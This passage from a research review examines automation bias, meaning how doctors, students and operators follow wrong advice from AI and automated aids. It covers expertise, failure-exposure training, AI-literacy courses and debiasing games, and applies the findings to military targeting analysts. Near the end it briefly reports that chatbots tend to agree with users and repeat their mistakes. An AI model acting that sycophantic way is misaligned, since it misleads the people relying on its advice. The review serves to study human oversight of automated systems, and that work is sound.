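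An even split of five results against five does not mean that expertise has no effect. A study can fail to find a clear relationship because it had too few experts, or because its experts were hardly better at the task than anyone else. Jackson and colleagues note that researchers defined expertise differently, some by years of experience and others by level of training, such as specialist, resident or student.

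Years of practice and completed medical training don't necessarily reflect the skill needed to recognise that the AI's advice is wrong. A Swedish doctor may have practised for 20 years but examined few ears, and a clinician who has finished medical training isn't necessarily a specialist in autism.

These experiments also tested clinical experience almost separately from experience with the tool. The participants were new to the tool, so the veterans had not spent years watching it work correctly, as experienced pilots have with their automation. Only one study in the review followed how people's use of AI changed over time.

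Experience also cannot help much when a task is so hard that experts do no better than beginners. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 German dermatologists judged from photographs whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Without advice, dermatologists with up to five years in the field were right 63.5 per cent of the time, and those with more than five years 64.1 per cent. AI advice raised both figures by about one percentage point. On this task, the senior dermatologists' extra years gave them almost no advantage in catching the AI's mistakes.

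On the three eardrum photographs with wrong advice, by contrast, the most experienced doctors had started 21 points ahead of the students. Knowledge may matter here because, according to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do. A doctor who doesn't know what fluid behind an eardrum looks like won't find it by thinking harder. Similarly, an analyst's experience would help more with a sharp image of an unusual vehicle than with a blurred image that could show anything.

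When the advice appears also matters. In the mammography experiment, radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. The dermatologists first gave their own answer on a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", and the AI's answer then appeared beside it. In the 569 cases where the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer only 82 times, or 14 per cent. Having their own answer to compare with the advice may protect beginners as well as veterans, and so narrow the gap between them.

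Judging first did not protect everyone equally. Participants in the eardrum study also judged first, yet they gave up more than half of their correct diagnoses. They diagnosed all 21 photographs before seeing any advice, whereas each dermatologist saw the advice immediately after answering. An earlier answer may protect less once a person has moved on to other cases.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice also has a drawback. When the dermatologists had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves only 10 per cent of the time. In the one experiment in the review by Jackson and colleagues that compared the two orders, clinicians did better when they saw the advice before making their own assessment. That would make sense if the advice was usually right, because people who have committed to an answer hold on to wrong answers as well as right ones.

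A targeting analyst normally sees the software's suggestion first, because that suggestion is often the reason for looking at a place at all. In this respect, the mammography experiment is a closer match than the dermatology one. A unit could try to imitate the dermatology set-up by showing the analyst the location and imagery before the software's identification, but the analyst would still know that the software had nominated something there.

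### Better judgement or less trust

If experienced clinicians follow wrong advice less often, they may be better at telling wrong advice from right, or they may follow less advice of every kind. These explanations are easy to confuse because a clinician who is more accurate than the tool can do well by ignoring it.

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time and a specialist does so 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the specialist will be right in about 69 per cent of the cases where they disagree. A trainee who is right only 65 per cent of the time will be right in about 32 per cent of disagreements. Always keeping their own answer is therefore a good policy for the specialist but a bad one for the trainee, although neither has looked at why the tool might be wrong in a given case.

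Jackson and colleagues see a similar pattern across the literature. More experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less and, as a group, had less to gain from it. But individual clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

The dermatology experiment provides the clearest evidence of plain distrust. Dermatologists with more experience trusted the AI less. Through that lower trust, each additional year of experience was associated with accepting right advice after a wrong first answer about 0.1 percentage points less often, and with keeping a right answer against wrong advice about 0.1 points more often. Thirty more years would change each rate by roughly three points. The effects were statistically significant but tiny, and they look like a slightly greater readiness to reject advice, right or wrong.

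In cases where either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both, the AI was right 71 per cent of the time. Even a small increase in these dermatologists' distrust, if it applied equally to good and bad advice, would therefore lose more right answers than it saved. Küper and colleagues accordingly recommend encouraging experienced physicians to engage with the system's suggestions and reconsider their first decisions.

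The eardrum study suggests the opposite. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, students kept their diagnosis about 52 per cent of the time, and the most experienced doctors about 40 per cent. These doctors were also the best at resisting wrong advice. We would expect both results if they were better at telling good advice from bad, but the study included only three wrong suggestions, and it is unclear how well the pattern would hold with more.

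The radiographer study offers some support for this. Right advice improved qualified radiographers' accuracy by 14.7 points and students' by 13.0, while wrong advice hurt the qualified group less. Yet the qualified radiographers reported changing their minds after the AI's verdict only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for students, so the changes they did make seem to have helped more. In the autism study, by contrast, when the software was right, trained clinicians made the right decision in 9 of 16 cases and trainees in 11 of 16. Leroy and colleagues suggest that trained clinicians may sometimes be too sceptical, but a difference of two decisions could easily be chance.

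Experts are sometimes better at telling right AI advice from wrong, but in the studies where they appear to be, they were also better at the task itself. When years of practice had not made clinicians more accurate, as in the dermatology experiment, they were only slightly more distrustful of the advice. A commander who wants to know whether experience has made analysts more accurate or only more distrustful would have to test them both with and without the software.

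### Sixty patients who contradict the label

Experience might also protect people by helping them learn, over many cases, that a tool is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians who had practised for more than ten years on average. They invented a disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", and a drug for it. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

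In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered whatever their label, so the labels were no guide to who would benefit from the drug. The physicians nevertheless treated 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest.

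In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. After seeing sixty outcomes, they had not learned that the labels were wrong or that the drug was useless.

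The physicians skewed their own evidence by acting on the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 19 recover, but treated only about 17 of the others and saw about 12 recover. The recovery rate was the same, but anyone who remembered the number of recoveries would think the drug worked better in the first group. In the second experiment, the drug was useless. Physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover this, but the average physician left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

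An analyst who acts on the software's confidence scores could skew the evidence in a similar way. If the unit follows up the high-scoring nominations and drops the low-scoring ones, almost all its confirmed targets will have high scores. That would make the scores look informative even if they were worthless. The unit could test the scores only by also following up some low-scoring nominations.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, so medical training gave no obvious protection. But the new experiments included no laypeople for direct comparison, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected. Doubting the AI did not visibly help either. In the first experiment, physicians' views of its reliability made no significant difference to whom they treated.

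The physicians had reasonable grounds for following the AI system. Nobody had told them whether it was validated or experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Both the disease and the drug were invented, so their medical knowledge could not help them, whereas an analyst can at least recognise a tractor in an image. The experiments tested whether years of medical practice make people better at learning from outcomes in general, and the physicians showed little sign of it. They also saw a clear result after every decision, which is better feedback than most analysts could hope for.

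### How much harm experience removes

Three of the experiments allow a rough comparison of the least and most experienced participants. The table shows how much accuracy each group lost to wrong advice, in percentage points and then as a share of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. The loss is measured from accuracy with correct suggestions in the mammogram experiment, and from accuracy before any advice in the other two.

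| Study | Points lost, least experienced | Points lost, most experienced | Share of correct answers lost, least experienced | Share of correct answers lost, most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 59.9 | 36.8 | 75% | 45% |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | 18 | 20 | 51% | 36% |
| Rainey and colleagues, X-rays | 9.6 | 4.3 | 16% | 6% |

Measured in percentage points, experience reduced the loss of accuracy by about 40 per cent for the mammograms and 55 per cent for the X-rays, but did not reduce it for the eardrums. The share of accuracy lost is arguably a fairer measure, because students who diagnose only 35 per cent of the photographs correctly have less accuracy to lose. By that measure, the most experienced clinicians lost between 30 and 60 per cent less in all three studies. This range is at best a rough guide to the size of the benefit, because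 the samples were small, the tasks were artificial, and only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics.

Experienced clinicians still made many errors when the AI gave them wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists misjudged 55 per cent of the mammograms, the most experienced doctors misdiagnosed 64 per cent of the eardrums, and the qualified radiographers misread 36 per cent of the X-rays. The AI did not cause all of these errors. The doctors had misdiagnosed 44 per cent of the same eardrums before they saw its advice, and the radiographers had misread 31 per cent of the X-rays. A unit that relies on experienced analysts to catch wrong nominations would have to allow for both the errors that the software causes and the ones that analysts make without it.

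## Training that exposes operators to automation failures

Experience partly protected some clinicians, but a targeting unit can't quickly give junior analysts years of experience reading imagery. It can use failure exposure, a form of training in which trainees encounter real or staged errors by the automated aid. An ordinary course only tells them that errors occur. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested failure exposure in a series of experiments published between 2006 and 2012, using a task that let them measure how much evidence each person looked at.

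### A task that records every check

People's accounts of their own checking are unreliable, as with the pilots who reported remembering cues that had not been there. The Berlin group instead hid the evidence until participants asked for it, so the researchers could see what each person checked.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives the fullest account of the task. A participant supervises the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which normally keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits automatically. Occasionally there is a fault, such as a leaking or jammed valve or a failed sensor. A red alarm comes on, an automated aid displays a diagnosis, and the participant decides whether to accept it and order the matching repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the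 alarm turns green if it was the right one. Otherwise the alarm stays red, and the participant has to keep the cabin stable by hand until they find the real fault.

The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. Each tank level, flow rate or graph of recent values then appears for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to identify most faults, though the most complicated faults also require the participant to adjust the system and watch what happens. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings were needed to check each diagnosis, so they could use the click log to calculate what share of them a participant had opened before accepting the aid's answer.

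Participants also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon as fast as they can whenever it appears. These side tasks take attention away from checking.

The participants were engineering students who spent about four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand before they worked with the aid. The researchers told all of them that the aid could be wrong and that they should check it. The comparison groups had therefore received the kind of warning that an ordinary course gives, but they hadn't seen the aid fail.

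### Wrong diagnoses and missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarises the group's first training experiment, which had 24 participants. Some trainees encountered wrong diagnoses from the aid during practice, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. Those who had encountered errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but the exposure only reduced complacency and did not eliminate it.

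The experiment is good evidence that exposure to automation failures increases checking, but it was too small to show much about whether exposure also reduces errors. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five participants (21 per cent) followed it. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference between them would have been barely statistically significant even if all five had come from the group without exposure.

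The trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses did not check the readings any more often while the aid was reporting nothing. They had become more careful about the aid's diagnoses, but apparently no more alert to faults it might miss. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so Bahner and colleagues designed a second experiment to test it.

This time the failures in training were missed alarms. Half of the trainees practised with an aid that correctly announced all ten faults, and the other half with one that missed two of the ten. All the trainees wrote down each fault they noticed. After each of the three 20-minute practice units, the experimenter told them how well they had done, so they knew about any fault they had overlooked.

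The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The analysis covered 23 students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions.

| Measure | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault, while the aid reported nothing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
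| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |

At the first missed alarm, the difference between the groups was very large, although the groups were so small that the percentages must represent two people out of eleven and eight out of ten. By the second missed alarm, the difference had almost disappeared. The students who had only been warned had now seen the aid miss a fault, and they did almost as well as those with special training. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the other group had from two in practice. The specially trained group didn't have to learn this during the test, which is valuable wherever the first failure could kill someone.

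The training did not reduce commission errors. About 74 per cent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost equal numbers from each group. Bahner and colleagues take this as evidence that training protects people only against the kinds of failure they have experienced.

The equal error rates support this less strongly than they appear to, because by the fourteenth fault everyone had met two missed alarms in the test itself, and the groups no longer differed much in experience. The first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test, provide a better comparison. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, so the trainees who had met missed alarms in training were no more thorough in checking the aid's output. The missed alarms in the test also helped surprisingly little. The aid missed a fault immediately before it gave the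 wrong diagnosis, and 17 of the 23 students still believed the diagnosis.

Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had routinely checked more of the evidence beforehand. During the first nine faults, they had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed the diagnosis. Students who overlooked the missed alarms were no more likely than others to follow the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of error are independent, though with only 23 students they could easily have missed a moderate link.

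Learning this narrowly makes some sense. People who have seen an aid overlook two faults but never misdiagnose one have no direct reason to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues call it desirable that people can tell a system's reliable functions from its unreliable ones, though they acknowledge that their result contrasts with earlier work in which distrust of one function spread to another. But if people learn this narrowly, a trainer can't expect one dramatic staged failure to make them vigilant in general. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each function of an aid and how it can fail. For an analyst, that would mean practising with cases where the aid omits a clinic as well as cases where it wrongly identifies a convoy.

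A later experiment compared the two kinds of failure. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. The automation was fully reliable for some of them, while for others it either misdiagnosed faults or failed to detect them. A week later, they all took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with missed faults encountered a wrong diagnosis, which fits the Berlin results. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors overall than missed faults did.

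Exposure to one kind of failure might make another more dangerous. An operator who has learned that the aid misses faults may be wary when it reports nothing but too trusting when it displays a diagnosis. This is speculation, but a course designer could test it by including a group exposed only to missed faults during training.

### One failure among 88 students

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports the largest of the Berlin experiments, with 88 students. The second experiment in the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues has the same sample size, design and statistics, so it is the same experiment and not a replication.

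All the students practised with an aid that worked, and then began a work session. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault, then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The other half got the same 5 or 20 correct diagnoses without the early failure, so the final wrong diagnosis was their first. The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

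The early failure came during work rather than training, but the students could hardly miss it. Anyone who accepted the wrong diagnosis would see the alarm still red after the repair. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
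| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Overall, experiencing one earlier automation failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. Everyone had also received a warning, so this reduction was in addition to any effect of the warning. This is the best evidence that exposure to failures reduces mistakes as well as increasing checking.

However, if one more student who had experienced an earlier failure had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the researchers' test. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 3 to 95 per cent. The early failure very probably helped, but the experiment can't establish whether it helped a little or a lot.

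Nearly all of the benefit also came from the students who met the second failure soon after the first. Students who had met an earlier failure made six fewer errors than those who had not when the second failure followed 5 correct diagnoses, but only one fewer when it followed 20. The protection may have been fading within two hours. This pattern may also be chance, because the students without an earlier failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses on errors, but groups of 22 are too small to rule one out.

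Reichenbach and colleagues do not report how often each group rejected correct diagnoses, so the early failure might have made the students more suspicious in general. That possibility is less worrying than usual in this task because the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, so anyone who opened and understood them could tell whether the diagnosis was correct. The students who had experienced a failure opened more of the readings.

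### Trust recovers while checking stays high

The researchers also asked the students at intervals how much they trusted the aid, on a ten-point scale. They hid the question among others about the rest of the life-support system to conceal the purpose of the experiment. The ratings showing how trust changed come from the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses.

Both groups trusted the aid quite highly after practice. Among the students who had no early failure, trust rose further over the first three blocks as the aid continued to be right, then dropped sharply when it first failed. Among those who had an early failure, trust fell steeply at once, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and recovered slowly over the next ten. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the wrong one. Even then, trust did not reach the level of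 the other group, which had risen in the meantime. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

Checking, by contrast, differed between the groups for the whole session, with no significant change in either. When the aid's diagnoses were right, the students with an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings needed to verify them, and the others opened 92.0 per cent. The first group therefore skipped only about a third as many readings. The extra checking seems to have taken little time, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to accept a diagnosis.

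The students' checking held up surprisingly well. By the simple rule used earlier for the pilots' expectations, someone who has seen the aid fail on its only diagnosis should put the chance of another failure at about 67 per cent. After 20 correct diagnoses, that estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. The students' trust changed roughly in line with this rule, but their checking did not. Perhaps they had formed a habit, or a few clicks seemed little effort to guard against even a small risk.

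In the 45-person experiment, too, the differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test a week later. Judging by the log of their clicks, the 88 students seemed to have retained the lesson, although someone who had only surveyed their trust after two hours might have concluded that it had largely worn off.

### Readings that people opened and did not take in

Counting clicks can also be misleading, as the first experiment in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper showed. They gave 42 engineering students one of three aids, while another 14 worked by hand. The simplest aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed what to do about it, and the third carried out the whole response once the student agreed. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

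Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the aids. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students working by hand diagnosed it correctly. The students with an aid also still had the skill to identify it. In the next block, when they had to work without the aid, they diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster.

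Eleven of the eighteen had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who followed the aid made the same clicks at the same pace as when it had been right.

Reichenbach and colleagues then tried to find out what such people had noticed. They stopped the simulation as soon as each of the 88 students had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The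 fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

These students show all three ways a wrong nomination can get past an analyst. Most had either skipped evidence or looked at it without taking it in, and only one had knowingly overridden it. The students were questioned after the decision, so a student might have noticed the low flow at first and then misremembered it to match the diagnosis. But of the 77 students who had rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked, so ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation for four of the five.

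The finding makes the exposed students' lasting habit of checking less reassuring. A person can keep opening the right readings long after they have stopped expecting to find anything in them. That would explain how two students could follow the wrong diagnosis after an early failure and 20 correct diagnoses, in a group whose recorded checking was almost perfect. Two people are too few to establish this explanation. Still, a unit that used the number of files opened as proof of verification could train analysts to open files without checking what is in them.

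### From engineering students to working operators

Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students reasonably similar to the people who supervise industrial systems. The students are less similar to targeting analysts, and they had used the aid for only hours. The researchers note that laboratory experiments compress effects that normally develop over months and years into a few hours. No Berlin experiment brought people back months later to see whether one wrong diagnosis still made them careful. The 45-person experiment left a week between training and test, which is a considerable improvement, but much more time passes between an analyst's course and a wrong nomination on deployment.

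The error rates also varied widely between experiments that used much the same task. Among students who had not yet seen a wrong diagnosis, about 20 per cent followed one in the 88-student experiment, 43 per cent in the first experiment of the 2012 paper, and 74 per cent in the missed-alarm experiment. The amount of practice and the design of the aid differed, and the difficulty of the final fault may have differed too. A unit therefore could not apply a rate from any of these experiments to its own analysts. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because exposure increased the relevant kind of checking in all three Berlin experiments that tested it.

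The aid also failed far more often than would be acceptable in a working system. In the missed-alarm training, it failed to flag one fault in five, and even in the longest version of the 88-student experiment, the exposed students saw two wrong diagnoses in 22. Trainees who see an aid fail that often may expect frequent failures, but they would then lose that expectation after a long run of correct output at work. If a trainer lowered the failure rate to a realistic level, most trainees would finish the course without seeing a failure.

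Checking was also unusually easy, because students could open the decisive readings within seconds and the answer was unambiguous. Even in this task, they checked less when checking took more effort. In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, students opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings when only two were needed. For the most complicated faults, where they also had to adjust the system and watch the effect, they completed 91.1 per cent of the necessary steps. Those with the most highly automated aid mostly still opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments. An analyst's most useful check is often laborious, such as requesting a new image, so the students' willingness to open readings may not carry over to analysts' work.

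### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote that review and took part in all of the Berlin experiments. He evidently saw no contradiction, since he also co-wrote the 2010 report on the 88 students, published the same year as the review, which suggests that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

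The two positions are compatible, because exposure reduced errors without eliminating them. The only group with no errors was the 22 students who met a second wrong diagnosis soon after the first. Because that group was so small, its true error rate could plausibly be up to about 13 per cent.

The Berlin results contradict a stronger reading of the review, that training makes no difference. People monitored the aid differently after about an hour of practice with missed alarms, and a single wrong diagnosis was enough to change how thoroughly they checked the next ones.

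## Whether warnings and AI-literacy courses are enough

Exposing analysts to the software's failures in training requires a simulator, a stock of cases with known answers and time away from work. It is much easier to tell them that the software can be wrong, or to send them on a course about AI. A warning alone doesn't seem to do much, since many of the Berlin students who had received one still followed the first wrong diagnosis they saw. A course can also explain why a model makes confident mistakes and let people practise judging its output.

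### Doctors with 20 hours of training

From June to August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The team reported the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources or ignore them. A random half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received recommendations without errors.

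The doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7).

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), these scores combine points for a correct diagnosis with points for listing other plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each one, and proposing next steps. A doctor who adopted ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis could therefore still earn some points. For the doctors' top diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was wider, at 18.3 points.

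The average also includes three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors had no effect on those three, the whole loss came from the other three and averaged about 28 points there (14 × 6 ÷ 3). But a doctor who caught one error might have started to distrust good recommendations as well, in which case some of the loss came from the cases with good advice.

The doctors could choose whether to use ChatGPT. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors from NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted it. If the other 30 per cent lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the three cases with errors, a large loss for people who had recently studied how to evaluate such output.

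### What a course leaves and what it removes

This trial can't show that AI-literacy training is ineffective, because every doctor had taken the course before the researchers divided them into groups. The 14 points therefore measure how susceptible the doctors were after training, not before it.

To find the effect of the course, researchers would also need untrained doctors, some with good advice and some with flawed advice:

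effect of the course = (points untrained doctors lose to wrong advice) − (points trained doctors lose to wrong advice)

The trial measured only the loss among trained doctors, which was 14 points. If untrained doctors would have lost 21 points on the same six cases, the course cut the loss by a third. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only 10, it increased the loss, perhaps because people who have learned to write good prompts feel safer relying on the answers.

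Adding the two untrained groups might not have settled the question. Judging by the width of the preprint's interval, a trial with four groups of 22 doctors would have measured the effect of the course to within about eight points either way. It could easily have missed a reduction in the loss from 14 points to 7, which would make the course well worth having.

Other medical studies have the same gap. All 60 doctors in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had trained in AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before they used a chatbot. Researchers have good reason to train every participant, since few hospitals would want untrained staff using these tools, but they then can't tell what the training achieved.

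The Pakistani trial shows that completing a course doesn't prove someone is protected from automation bias. Even if every analyst in a targeting unit has passed an AI-literacy course, the unit still doesn't know how many wrong target nominations they would accept.

### Comparisons with people who had no course

Trials that compare trained and untrained professionals are hard to find. Skitka's experiment comes fairly close, but its participants were students. Those who had the two kinds of error explained to them made fewer commission errors. More recent comparisons involve schoolchildren and online volunteers.

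In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Seventy-six of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, where they practised judging answers and revising prompts. Two days later, all 116 solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

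Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7 per cent. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts, 74.4 per cent against 79.2, though that difference could easily be chance. These averages give a d′, a measure of how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, of about 0.6 for the workshop group and 0.4 for the rest. The workshop may have slightly improved this ability, or it may have made pupils readier to reject prompts in general. The statistical test that would distinguish these explanations was inconclusive.

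The groups differed more clearly in what they did after accepting a poor prompt. Pupils who had attended the workshop asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. The workshop group's final answers were also modestly better.

This is encouraging for two hours of teaching, but the school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also left out checking facts against outside sources, which is the main part of verification for an analyst. A pupil can spot a vague answer just by reading it, but an analyst may not spot a wrong nomination that way, because it can still be precise.

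Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such tests. The pupils' answers about their attitudes to AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some of the American adults recruited online learned about AI by playing the part of a language model being trained. This group rated its own AI literacy about half a standard deviation higher than a control group rated its own. Trust in AI fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, possibly because the control group's material also discussed AI's limitations. A course organiser could report higher literacy and lower trust as a success without knowing whether anyone had become better at rejecting wrong advice.

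Teaching can also improve the advice a chatbot gives. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they may repeat a user's mistake as a recommendation. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that teaching people about AI and prompting made the chatbot less likely to copy their incorrect rankings, although their errors still spread into its answers. An analyst who asks a system to confirm that some trucks are military runs a similar risk, and a course could at least teach analysts to ask a more neutral question.

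### Training games for intelligence analysts

American intelligence agencies were trying to train people out of biased judgment well before chatbots. IARPA, their research agency, ran a programme called Sirius to investigate whether video games could teach players to recognise and reduce their own cognitive biases (*Iterative Design of Serious Games*, 2021).

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether two games reduced six biases that IARPA considered important in intelligence analysis. Two of the six, confirmation bias and anchoring, resemble automation bias, which was not tested. Confirmation bias is the tendency to gather and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already thinks. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first information one considers. When an analyst opens a machine nomination, the software's identification is usually the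 first information they see, and it is also the idea they are supposed to test.

The participants were paid volunteers in Pittsburgh, not analysts. In one game, which took about an hour, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that invited biased reasoning. After each level, they saw how biased their choices had been and were given practice problems. Other volunteers watched a 30-minute video that explained the same biases and suggested remedies, but they got no practice or feedback. Everyone took a bias test before the training, straight afterwards, and again 8 or 12 weeks later.

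The table shows how far bias fell from its level before training, in standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Bias | Training | Reduction straight afterwards | Reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Game | 1.09 | 0.58 (8 weeks) |
| Confirmation bias | Video | 0.38 | 0.26 (8 weeks) |
| Anchoring | Game | 0.70 | 0.63 (12 weeks) |
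| Anchoring | Video | 0.80 | 0.66 (12 weeks) |

The game's effect on confirmation bias shrank by almost half in eight weeks, while the effects on anchoring mostly lasted. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from having taken a similar test before. The evidence that the game reduced confirmation bias more than the video did is stronger, because Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to one or the other.

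The video taught people more about bias than the game did. Immediately after training in the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on recognising biases and telling them apart, and players scored 59. But the players showed less bias in their own judgments. The pilots in the false fire-warning trial had a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour. An exam at the end of an AI-literacy course would measure only people's knowledge of bias.

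At eight weeks, players had also improved by 0.65 standard deviations on forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught. This is more hopeful than the Berlin group's finding that practice with missed alarms did not protect students from wrong diagnoses. The game used several kinds of problem and explained what they had in common, which may be why its training transferred better.

### A test that nobody announced

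People may behave differently when they know they are being tested for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, avoided this by hiding the test in ordinary coursework. Business students in Paris signed up for a session with the missing-neighbour game. They also worked on a case about a motor-racing team for one of their courses, and nobody told them the two were connected. Some students happened to play the game before the case and others did not.

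The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students had to decide whether to race on a cold day despite a risk of engine failure. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and a second showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Students had to compare the two graphs to see that the engine was almost certain to fail, much as an analyst may need a second image to see that the first was misleading.

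Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of the 108 who had not. According to the paper's abstract, the trained students were 29 per cent less likely to make the wrong choice, but these shares give a figure of about 19 per cent.

Students chose their own sessions, so keener or more careful people might have played earlier. The trained group scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the difference in decisions remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades. They also compared just the 50 students who had played within a day of the case, before or after, since these students were probably more alike. Among them, 50 per cent of the trained and 86 per cent of the untrained chose to race.

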